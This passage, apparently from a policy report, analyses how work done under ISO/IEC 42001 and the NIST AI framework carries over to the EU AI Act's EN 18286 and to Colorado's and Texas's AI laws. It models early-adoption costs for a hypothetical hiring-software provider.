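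ISO/IEC 42001 gives firms a process for testing, but EN 18286 requires results for each system. A certified firm might have a good policy of testing every model before release. Under the draft of EN 18286, it would also have to translate the Act's general requirements into specific ones for the hiring software, such as a maximum error rate for each group of applicants. It would then have to show that the software met them. The draft refers to prEN 18229-2 for methods of testing accuracy. Until that standard is ready, providers have to choose and defend their own methods.

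The monitoring requirements in the two texts look similar but can involve quite different work. A firm can satisfy much of ISO/IEC 42001 by checking that its reviews take place, its staff follow procedures and its objectives are on track. Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how each high-risk system performs throughout its life. For hiring software, most of that data belongs to the employers who use it. The provider may have to change its contracts and build a way for employers to send it data, and an audit of the provider's own offices would not show any of this.

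BSI's slides show no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for reporting serious incidents. This slightly understates the overlap, because the standard has an optional control for telling users about incidents, and a firm could use the same internal alerts to warn its lawyers. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report one to the authorities within fifteen days of learning about it, and sooner in the worst cases. A firm whose certified procedure refers incidents to a monthly committee could follow that procedure and still miss the deadline.

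Dealing with authorities is a smaller task. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a firm to decide what it communicates, when and to whom. The provider has to add procedures for answering an authority's questions, handing over documents and working with a notified body if it needs one. It could write these procedures in a few days, but making the documents usable by an authority will take longer.

### Two meanings of risk

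Risk management may need the most adaptation, because ISO's management standards focus on the organisation's objectives, while the Act focuses on harm to people.

In an invented example, hiring software screens 20,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them. The firm estimates a 1% chance each year of a €300,000 legal claim, so its expected loss is €3,000 a year, probably too little to interest its managers. But 400 people have lost a chance at a job, and if most of them are over fifty, the software may also be discriminating by age. The €3,000 could be a correct estimate of the firm's risk, but it would be almost irrelevant to the risk to applicants, which Article 9 is about.

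The draft of EN 18286 covers both kinds of risk in separate sections. Section 6.1 covers risks to the functioning of the quality system, such as a key employee leaving or an audit running late. A conventional ISO risk register fits there quite well. Section 8.1 covers the risks of the AI systems themselves, and this is the section the draft links to the Act's requirement for a risk management system. A firm that copied its whole register into section 8.1 would be listing risks to its quality system where the draft calls for the risks of its AI systems.

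A firm can start from the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. For the hiring software, that assessment should already mention applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. The firm would have to add how likely and how serious the harm is, what it changed in the design to prevent the harm, and which test shows that the change worked. The firm also has less freedom in choosing a response under the Act, because a provider first has to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards for those that remain.

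The coming standard on risk, prEN 18228, goes further in how a provider can check its protections for fundamental rights. Under its definition of verification, which the draft of EN 18286 reproduces, a provider can consult people whom the system may affect, test the safeguards in real conditions, ask independent experts to review them, or consult the public bodies that enforce those rights. Many firms will have done their ISO impact assessment at a desk, with a few colleagues and a template, which is a reasonable start but would not count as any of these checks.

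The draft of EN 18286 advises providers to begin consulting affected people before designing a system and to continue through testing. It suggests identifying the groups most at risk, choosing a suitable way to reach them, and recording the results and reporting them back. This is guidance rather than a requirement. But a firm that finished its software in 2025 can no longer consult applicants before designing it, and a late consultation may reveal faults that are expensive to fix. Starting early therefore helps with this part of the work, provided that the firm begins by consulting people outside the company.

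### What the 70–80% figure counts

Vendors often put the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act at 70–80%, or say that the standard provides that share of the "foundation". They have certificates, software or advice to sell, which does not make the figure wrong. The trouble is that it means little without knowing what they counted. The same documents can support almost any answer:

| What is counted | Matched | Share |
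|---|---|---|
| Main clauses of EN 18286 for which BSI considers ISO/IEC 42001 the closest relative | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Pages that those five clauses take up in the October 2025 draft | about 13 of 29 | 45% |
| Elements of Article 17(1) that the draft links only to matched parts of those clauses | 2 of 13 | 15% |

None of the three percentages is the true measure of coverage. The two elements in the last row are communication and accountability, and counting communication is generous because Naderi and colleagues list communication with regulators among the things that EN 18286 adds. But the last row also excludes partial overlap, such as ISO/IEC 42001's controls on data and testing, which could save a firm a good deal of work.

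The clause count also measures little that is specific to AI. A second correspondence table in the draft compares EN 18286 with ISO 9001, and it is almost the same as the table for ISO/IEC 42001. Both have blanks beside the regulatory strategy and the whole clause on operating and controlling AI systems. The tables are so similar because ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 have the same main headings in the same order. By this measure, a company with a good ISO 9001 quality system but no experience with AI would be nearly as well prepared as an AI company certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

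BSI's slides also divide EN 18286 into parts of about 47%, 37% and 16%, to work out how much of it an auditor could apply to a provider with no high-risk systems. The first two parts add up to 84%, which is easy to misread as overlap with ISO/IEC 42001, but the calculation didn't involve that standard.

A share of clauses is not a share of cost, because some clauses take an afternoon to satisfy and others take a team several months. The carry-over that matters to a firm's budget is

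*c* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*s*<sub>n</sub>,

where *w* is each requirement's share of the total cost and *s* is the fraction of that requirement that the firm's earlier work already meets. Counting clauses amounts to assuming that every *w* is the same.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider spends €20,000 on each of the five organisational clauses and €150,000 on each of the two product clauses. ISO/IEC 42001 covers all of the organisational work and a fifth of the product work. It therefore covers 77% of the standard by number of clauses, which is within the vendors' range, but 40% by cost (€160,000 out of €400,000). In the opening example, an early adopter with a 40% carry-over paid 15% more in total than a firm that waited.

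How much a management standard saves depends mainly on how compliance costs divide between organisational and product work, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI. The FDA's estimates for medical devices imply that design controls made up about 93% of the work, but they are a rough guide at best because they are old and AI software is a different product. If testing and design make up even half that share of AI compliance costs, a standard that mainly covers management will save less than its clause count suggests.

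All these comparisons concern Article 17 and the standard written for it. Providers must also meet Articles 9 to 15, so having 77% of the quality system in place does not mean a firm has met 77% of the Act's requirements.

### What providers say, and which early work they can keep

Interviews and surveys of providers could settle some of this, but the available ones don't yet. Kilian and colleagues interviewed firms including Mistral, which develops large language models, and Helsing, a defence company, before EN 18286 was available even as a public draft. They estimated that firms needed at least a year, but this does not show whether firms with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needed less time.

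A more useful survey would ask certified and uncertified providers to record the hours they spend on each of Article 17's thirteen elements as they adopt EN 18286. Researchers could start collecting these records now, because the standard has been published and the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Without such records, the texts are the best guide to which early work a firm can expect to keep.

A certified firm should be able to reuse its document control system, training records, management reviews and log of problems and corrections with few changes. It may need to add a column to the log showing which AI systems each problem affects, because the draft of EN 18286 gives the example of checking whether a fault in one system also exists in others. An inventory of AI systems is also worth keeping, because the firm needs one to work out which of its products are high-risk.

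The risk register, impact assessments, data rules, testing procedures and supplier checks need more adaptation, and how much depends on how the firm wrote them. If a testing procedure requires a named person to approve documented results, the firm can keep it but will need new criteria. A one-page promise to test responsibly will save the firm almost nothing. Two firms with identical certificates could therefore face very different compliance costs under the Act.

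Some of the early work has no use under the Act. The record of which ISO controls a firm chose or rejected is essential for certification, but a provider cannot use it to justify skipping an element of Article 17. Scores that rank AI risks by their effect on the firm's revenue are irrelevant to Article 9. The October 2025 draft of the Act's standard had no separate clause on internal audits and only recommended continual improvement. ISO/IEC 42001 requires both, so a firm may have been doing more in those areas than the Act's standard requires.

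The largest waste may come from certifying systems that the Act barely regulates. A firm with thirty AI systems, two of them high-risk, might assess all thirty to the same depth for its certificate. It would need to check every system briefly to find the two, but most of the detailed work on the other twenty-eight doesn't help it comply with Article 17. The fees for the certification audit and yearly follow-up visits don't go toward compliance either.

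## The NIST framework and American AI laws

A firm can follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework without paying for certification, because NIST doesn't certify firms. Colorado and Texas gave the framework a role in their AI laws, in 2024 and 2025 respectively. Colorado repealed its act before it took effect, so its experience shows what can happen to firms' early work when an AI law changes.

### How a firm uses the framework

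The framework's four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing a result for the firm to achieve. NIST intends govern to apply to all of a firm's AI work, while the other three can apply to one system at a time. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might go through them like this:

1. Govern: it lists its AI systems, decides who is responsible for them and sets limits on the risks it will accept.
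2. Map: it records what the hiring software is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
3. Measure: it tests the software, for example by comparing how often it wrongly rejects applicants of different ages, and keeps the results.
4. Manage: it decides whether to release, repair or withdraw the software, and plans what to do if something goes wrong in use.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting, such as hiring. A firm can also write one profile of what it does now and another of what it wants to do, and use the differences as a list of tasks. NIST also publishes its own profiles. Its Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confident false statements, and suggests just over 200 actions.

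Without an official certificate, a firm can only show its own records. Good evidence would be a dated inventory, test results for a specific version of the software, and minutes showing that managers acted on those results. A policy that only says it is "aligned with NIST" is weak evidence. The firm can pay an outsider to review its records, but NIST will not endorse the conclusion.

There are no reliable figures on how many firms use the framework. NIST points to examples of organisations that use it but gives no count, and firms don't have to register. A useful survey would also have to measure how many of the 72 subcategories each firm had worked through.

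### What Colorado and Texas offered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. As LexBlog explains, the NIST framework helped to define what counted as a reasonable risk management programme under the act, and it could help a firm establish an affirmative defence.

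The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is narrower. It bans certain uses of AI, and most of the bans that apply to private firms depend on intent. For example, a firm may not build a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", but unequal results alone do not prove that intent.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Texas's 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of reasonable care | For firms that complied with the act and the attorney general's rules | For every defendant |
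| Factor in judging a firm | A deployer's risk programme had to be "reasonable considering" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | None |
| Defence | For a firm that found and fixed its violation and otherwise complied with one of those frameworks | For a firm that finds its violation through internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework |

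Following the framework did not give a firm the presumption of reasonable care in either state. In Colorado the firm had to comply with the act itself to get the presumption, and in Texas every defendant starts with it, though the attorney general can try to rebut it. The Texas act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard would probably qualify as an internationally recognised framework.

Under the Texas defence, substantial compliance with a framework is not enough on its own to protect a firm, although DLA Piper (2025) lists it as if it were. The statute mentions it only in a list of ways that a firm might discover its own violation. The others are feedback, testing and following state agencies' guidelines, and a firm that discovers a violation in one of these ways gets the same protection without following any framework.

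Suppose a manager secretly tells engineers to mark down applicants over fifty. If the firm's internal review uncovers this, the firm could defend itself by showing that the review found it and that its practices substantially complied with a recognised framework. If the attorney general finds out first, the firm cannot use this defence, even if it has followed the framework for years. Substantial compliance could also be hard to prove, because the act doesn't define the term and the Generative AI Profile is a long list of suggestions from which firms choose. The firm would have to justify its choices.

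The defence is also worth less because the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing, so it matters most for violations that a firm cannot fix. These carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. If a firm had a 1% chance each year of one such violation at the maximum penalty, a defence that always worked would save it an average of $2,000 a year. The saving would be larger if one faulty system led to many violations, but few firms could justify a full risk programme by this saving alone.

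The records may be more useful than the defence. After receiving a complaint through the state's website, the Texas attorney general can demand that a firm describe its system's purpose, data, performance measures and known limitations, and how it monitors the system. A firm that has mapped and measured the system could answer most of this from its files. Colorado's 2024 act required deployers to include very similar information in a yearly impact assessment, so a firm could have used many of the same records in both states.

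### Colorado's law changed before it took effect

Firms had reason to expect changes to Colorado's 2024 AI act. According to the National Law Review, Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and a magistrate judge froze enforcement, the legal news site LawFuel reports. Legislators passed a replacement by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

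Polis signed the new act, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. One of its sponsors, Robert Rodriguez, said of the first law, "It was pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

Colorado's new act applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The repeal also removed the provisions that gave weight to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

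Some preparation for the old act kept its value:

| Work done for the 2024 act | Value under the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| List of AI systems used in important decisions | Still useful, but the firm must sort the systems again under the new test |
| Notices to the people affected | Still useful, though the wording may have to change |
| Procedure for human review | Still useful |
| Technical descriptions for customers and records of use | Still useful, with changes to their contents |
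| Yearly impact assessments | No longer required |
| Risk management programme | No longer required |

*Colorado Replaced Its AI Law*, a briefing from the compliance vendor Tech Jack Solutions, calls programmes built for the old act "over-engineered". That is fair for Colorado, but their assessments may have other uses. California's privacy rules require risk assessments for some of the same kinds of decision, and a firm that knows what data its hiring software uses can more easily explain a rejection to an applicant.

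Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm spent $30,000 on its inventory and technical descriptions, $40,000 on notices and human review, and $80,000 on its risk programme and impact assessments. If the first two items carried over completely and the rest had no other use, $70,000 of the $150,000 would have been well spent, or just under half. Under the same assumptions, a firm that read Polis's warning and started with the first two items would have wasted no money.

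Firms that waited still have little time to prepare. The attorney general must adopt rules on the new act's disclosures by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The rules were still in draft at the end of October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of firms' duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, so there is no official figure to compare early spending with.

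Early adopters cannot finish the work yet either. The Chamber wants to narrow the draft's presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. A firm can safely list its tools now, but it may have to revise its list of which ones the act covers. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so some firms face both deadlines at once.

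### A framework that the government can rewrite

NIST is still revising the framework to remove mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change, as the White House ordered in July 2025.

The direct effect on a firm's work may be small. One of the framework's 19 categories is about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and one subcategory is about assessing the environmental impact of a firm's AI. NIST could keep a separate subcategory, on testing for unfairness and bias, without disobeying the order. Firms should keep doing those tests anyway, because American discrimination law does not depend on the framework.

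The Generative AI Profile is more exposed, although the order named only the main framework. Its twelve risks include harmful bias, environmental impact and threats to the integrity of information. If NIST rewrote the profile to match the order, firms in Texas would be affected directly, because the state's defence refers to the profile's "most recent version". Colorado's 2024 act also referred to the latest version of the framework. Neither act gave firms a transition period, so a firm that complied with NIST's text could have to catch up as soon as a new version appeared. The FDA avoided this problem by adopting a fixed edition of ISO 13485, but this risks leaving the law behind the standard. In Texas, a firm that disliked NIST's changes could follow another recognised framework instead.

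For now, NIST has mostly been adding material. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport. It is also drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which adds priorities for AI to its existing Cybersecurity Framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and people suing companies could come to treat this profile as a benchmark. The profile could then affect firms in court even though no law requires them to follow it.

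NIST has also begun to cover AI agents, systems that can take actions on their own. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update its general guidelines on security incident response, following a workshop with more than 400 participants. In November NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI agents and defenses against them, and is taking comments until 18 December. Firms don't have to follow any of this advice, but those that want to keep up with it have more to read and more procedures to update, which adds to the yearly cost of early adoption.

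The NIST framework's name could also change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that agencies do not need to rewrite older documents and that state laws and contracts can keep using "AI". The next day, NIST still listed the framework under its original name. The Texas act cites the Generative AI Profile by its full title, so if the title changed, lawyers could dispute whether the act still refers to the profile, though a court would probably treat it as the same document.

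The framework is a fairly safe guide to what a firm should record about its systems, but a less safe basis for legal protection. If NIST deletes a subcategory, the firm's test results will remain true and may still be useful. But NIST can change what a firm must do to qualify for the Texas defence, and the state can withdraw the defence altogether. Federal action could also block enforcement of state AI laws. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act in June 2025, he instructed state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law later prohibited states from enforcing AI rules.

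ISO/IEC 42001 is harder for any one government to rewrite, because an international committee controls it. Certified firms also usually get time to adjust to a new edition. When ISO and the IEC revised their main security standard in 2022, certified firms had three years to move to the new version. But an international committee could not have stopped Colorado's legislature from repealing its provisions on both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

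### Reusing the work in Europe

A firm that follows the NIST framework gets no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the framework is guidance from an American agency and not a harmonised European standard.

The framework is nevertheless closer to the Act than ISO/IEC 42001 in two respects. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and it explicitly includes harm to individuals and society. It also recommends that firms map and measure particular systems, which is where a firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have most left to do. A firm that has applied NIST's framework thoroughly to its hiring software could therefore be better prepared for the expensive part of the Act than a certified competitor, but it would not have this advantage if it had used only the govern function.

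The table shows what a provider could reuse:

| Output | Use under the AI Act | What the provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | Finding the high-risk ones | Each system's intended purpose and legal category, and the firm's role |
| Impact assessment | Starting the risk management that Article 9 requires | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evidence that the safeguards work |
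| Test records | Supporting the technical documentation and claims about accuracy | Results for the version on sale, judged against measures and thresholds set in advance |

The firm may also have to reconsider some of its decisions. If it has recorded a 2% rate of wrongly rejected applicants as acceptable, which NIST allows, the AI Act could still require it to lower that rate through better design. The test that produced the 2% figure would still be useful.

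Colorado's 2024 act would have accepted an impact assessment written for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect" to the one Colorado required. The EU AI Act has no such rule for American assessments, so a provider must check its old assessment against each European requirement and add whatever is missing.

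## Adopting now or waiting under the AI Act's new dates

Companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU now have longer to decide whether to adopt a standard early. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

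### Why the dates moved

The standards were late, and many national governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) argued that complying without harmonised standards would cost companies about 34% more.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, whose members had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early. A fifth of those who answered expected their costs to rise by at least 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no estimate. The average is 34% only if one counts those companies as expecting no increase, and excluding them raises it to 57%. The percentages also imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

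The Commission applied the 34% to its 2021 estimate of what the rules would cost all providers and concluded that the delay would save businesses €68–204 million a year. It did no separate impact assessment for the Omnibus because it considered the changes technical, according to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's researchers.

The Commission proposed that the rules for stand-alone systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. SMEunited, a small-business association, supported tying the date to standards, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, asked for fixed dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so companies know when the rules start but may not have all the standards by then. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the drafts on bias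 and data quality were not due to go out for public comment until September 2026.

### Existing systems and smaller firms

A high-risk system already on the EU market when the rules begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. The provider can keep selling the same type and model, even to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The cut-off for the exemption moved with the deadline, so a hiring tool launched in January 2027 can now qualify. It is less clear how many updates the tool could have before losing the exemption. The amended article refers to "significant changes", but the regulation's introduction says the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged".

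The Omnibus also extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which the Commission expects to save about €2,000 per system. Their quality management systems can be proportionate to their size. Their maximum fines are also lower; for a company with a turnover of €60 million, the maximum for breaking a provider's main duties falls from €15 million to €1.8 million. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify parts of the quality system, which only the very smallest firms could do before.

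### Who gained and who lost

Companies that had put off their preparations gained the most from the delay. Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that European banks were among those that welcomed it.

A company that was ready for August 2026 has to maintain its quality system for sixteen months before the law requires one. *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a page by the software company SoftwareSeni, puts this upkeep at €71,000 a year, so the delay could cost the company about €95,000. It could save some of that by suspending audits and reviews, but would have to restart them later. Small American companies that had prepared for the Sarbanes-Oxley auditor's attestation fared worse, because Congress eventually cancelled that requirement for them. The EU has only postponed the high-risk rules, so most of the early work should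 still be useful.

For some products, the Omnibus changed the rules as well as the dates. AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer that had treated such software as high-risk to be cautious may have done unnecessary work. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect the AI Act's. Machinery makers should be able to keep most of their early work, but they may need to reorganise the documents.

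Early adopters can pay twice, as with the rule on training staff to understand AI, which has applied since February 2025. In the AI Pact survey, 54% of respondents said that uncertainty about this rule had caused them extra costs, even though they had already been training staff voluntarily. The Omnibus then weakened the rule, so companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

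One change helps companies that start early. It already lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, without waiting until December 2027. EU privacy law normally restricts such data, but testing hiring software for discrimination can require it, as when a provider needs to know applicants' ethnic origin.

### What compliance might cost

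The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the maximum cost of compliance at about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify some systems. Its staff repeated these figures in 2025 but acknowledged there were "no reliable calculations" of the actual costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites far higher estimates of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs.

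Much of the disagreement is about the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Commission left this cost out because its staff believed that most AI companies already had such a system. Ben Mueller, who wrote a competing study for the Center for Data Innovation, included it and said that setting up a system costs hundreds of thousands of euros. With its €10,000 figure, the Commission therefore assumes that a company's earlier work already covers the quality system, which is too optimistic if that work was ISO/IEC 42001.

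More recent cost estimates still disagree. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system to the Commission. Jori (2026), in *Real EU AI Act Compliance Cost for a 5-Person Startup*, estimates first-year costs of €50,000–80,000 or more for a tiny firm with a hiring system, but this includes an outside assessment that the Act doesn't require for hiring software. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, estimates about €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system and €2.88 million for a large one with twenty-five. The large organisation's cost per system is lower, at about €115,000, because Standard Intelligence expects it to reuse its quality system and monitoring tools.

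SoftwareSeni gives the most detailed breakdown of compliance costs, but its range for setting up a quality system, €193,000–330,000, repeats a 2021 study for the Commission. Another SoftwareSeni page, *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, traces a figure for providers' initial costs to an industry statement that cites the Commission's impact assessment. Some of the published figures are therefore five years old, and most of the others come from companies that sell compliance services.

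### The break-even condition

Early adoption lowers a company's expected total cost when

*q* · [*p* · *s* · *C* − (1 − *p*) · *U*] + *B* > *E*,

where

- *q* is the chance that the law will bind the company
- *p* is the chance that the authorities will accept its early practices
- *s* is the carry-over, as a share of the cost of compliance
- *C* is the cost of complying from scratch
- *U* is the cost of rework if the authorities reject the practices
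- *B* is the value of any other benefits, such as new customers
- *E* is everything the company spends early, including upkeep.

If the law applies, the company saves *sC* if the authorities accept its early work, but saves nothing and pays *U* if they reject it. They might accept some practices and reject others, but the simple version shows what matters.

The chance that a standard will be accepted can change quickly. On 23 July, BSI was already advertising that EN 18286 gave a presumption of conformity, almost three months before the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. A company that adopted it in July took the risk that the Commission would not cite it, which a company adopting it today does not face.

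The company should also discount later sums, because money it doesn't have to spend yet can earn a return. At 8% a year, €100 due in a year is equivalent to about €93 now, which makes waiting slightly more attractive.

If *q* and *p* are both 100% and the work costs the same early or late, *E* equals *sC* plus upkeep. Early adoption then makes the cost fall sooner without reducing it.

The company benefits from adopting early only if the same work would cost more later or if early adoption brings other benefits. If *q* and *p* are both 90%, the early work has only an 81% chance of counting. To make up for that uncertainty, the late work would have to cost about 23% more than the early work, even before upkeep, rework and discounting.

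Waiting could cost more if there is a rush for consultants, but missing standards can also make early work more expensive. The Commission's 34% figure was an attempt to measure that added expense, which matters less for the quality system than for the requirements that still lack a harmonised standard.

### A provider of recruitment software

A hypothetical company has 300 employees and a turnover of €60 million. Its only high-risk product is software for ranking job applicants, and it has no quality system yet. It plans to launch a redesigned version of the software just after 2 December 2027, so the exemption for existing systems will not cover it. The company can do its own assessment of the software because, among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems may need a notified body.

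The company has three choices. It could get ISO/IEC 42001 certification in the first half of 2027 and do the remaining legal work in the second half. It could build its quality system to EN 18286 in the first half and work on the software itself in the second half, when more of the technical standards may be ready. Or it could start everything in July 2027.

The midpoints of SoftwareSeni's ranges give a total compliance cost of about €400,000. This includes €260,000 for the quality system, €50,000 for self-assessment, €45,000 for technical documentation, €37,500 for legal advice and €7,500 for registration. It excludes training and software, as well as running costs after the rules begin, which should be similar whichever option the company chooses.

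| Input | ISO/IEC 42001 now | EN 18286 now | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from scratch (*C*) | €400,000 | €400,000 | Vendor's midpoints |
| Legal work done early (*sC*) | €104,000 | €260,000 | ISO: assumed to be 40% of the quality system; EN: all of it |
| Carry-over (*s*) | 26% | 65% | Calculated from the rows above |
| Upkeep and extras | €60,000 | €36,000 | ISO: assumption, including audit fees; EN: vendor's upkeep for six months |
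| Early spending (*E*) | €164,000 | €296,000 | Sum of early work, upkeep and extras |
| Chance the law binds the company (*q*) | 90% | 90% | Assumption |
| Chance of acceptance (*p*) | 80% | 95% | Assumption |
| Rework (*U*) | €50,000 | €50,000 | Assumption |
| Other benefits (*B*) | €0 | €0 | Starting assumption |

The company spends the later sums about half a year after the early ones, so at 8% a year each later euro counts as 96 cents. The expected costs are:

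| | ISO/IEC 42001 now | EN 18286 now | Wait until mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early spending | €164,000 | €296,000 | €0 |
| Expected later spending | €282,000 | €134,000 | €346,000 |
| Expected total | €446,000 | €430,000 | €346,000 |

Waiting costs the least overall, about €85,000 less than adopting EN 18286 now and €100,000 less than adopting ISO/IEC 42001. But adopting EN 18286 now leaves the smallest bill for the second half of 2027.

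### What would change the answer

Even if the company were certain that the law would apply and that the authorities would accept its work, adopting EN 18286 now would cost about €46,000 more than waiting, because of upkeep and discounting. The result also doesn't depend much on which published cost estimate is right. If every cost were half as large, waiting would still be cheapest, but by half as much.

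Higher prices for late work could change the answer. If building the same quality system cost 40% more in the second half of 2027, adopting EN 18286 now would break even. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 now would break even only if the work it replaces cost 140% more, which seems very unlikely even in a rush.

The result for ISO/IEC 42001 also depends on how much of the early work carries over. Certification would break even if the same €164,000 of early spending replaced €250,000 of legal work, or about 62% of the total cost instead of 26%. If the 70–80% overlap that vendors advertise were a share of cost, certification now would save the company at least €20,000. The comparison with Article 17 suggests the true share is much lower.

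Other benefits could change the decision too. Getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate now would be justified if a customer insisted on one and brought in more than about €100,000 of extra profit. An employer that wanted evidence of compliance with the Act itself might prefer EN 18286.

Time is probably the most important input for this company. If it starts in July 2027, it has five months before the rules begin, but Kilian and colleagues thought companies needed twelve. At that pace it would finish seven months late, compared with one month late if it started in January. If each month's delay to the new version costs €25,000 in profit, the six months saved by starting early are worth about €130,000, after discounting and allowing for the chance that the law won't bind the company. Adopting EN 18286 now would then be about €45,000 cheaper than waiting, and early adoption would break even if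 it prevented about four months of delay.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 now would help less with the deadline. If the standard covered 26% of the work, it might save about three months, but the company would still be about €35,000 worse off than if it had waited.

The exemption for existing systems can reverse this again. If the company launched its redesigned version in November 2027, it could keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk rules until it made a significant change to the design. The law would then be much less likely to bind the company soon, and early compliance work would be much less useful. Relying on the exemption would be risky for a company that improves its software every few months, and it would give only temporary relief for software intended for public employers. But a company with a stable product could reasonably choose to do so.

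Waiting until July would not remove all the uncertainty either. The Commission's guidance on how to monitor systems after sale, including a template for the plan each provider must write, isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin. If the company works through one or two clauses of EN 18286 in January and records the hours, it will have a better idea of whether five months is enough, for a small fraction of the work the whole system would take.
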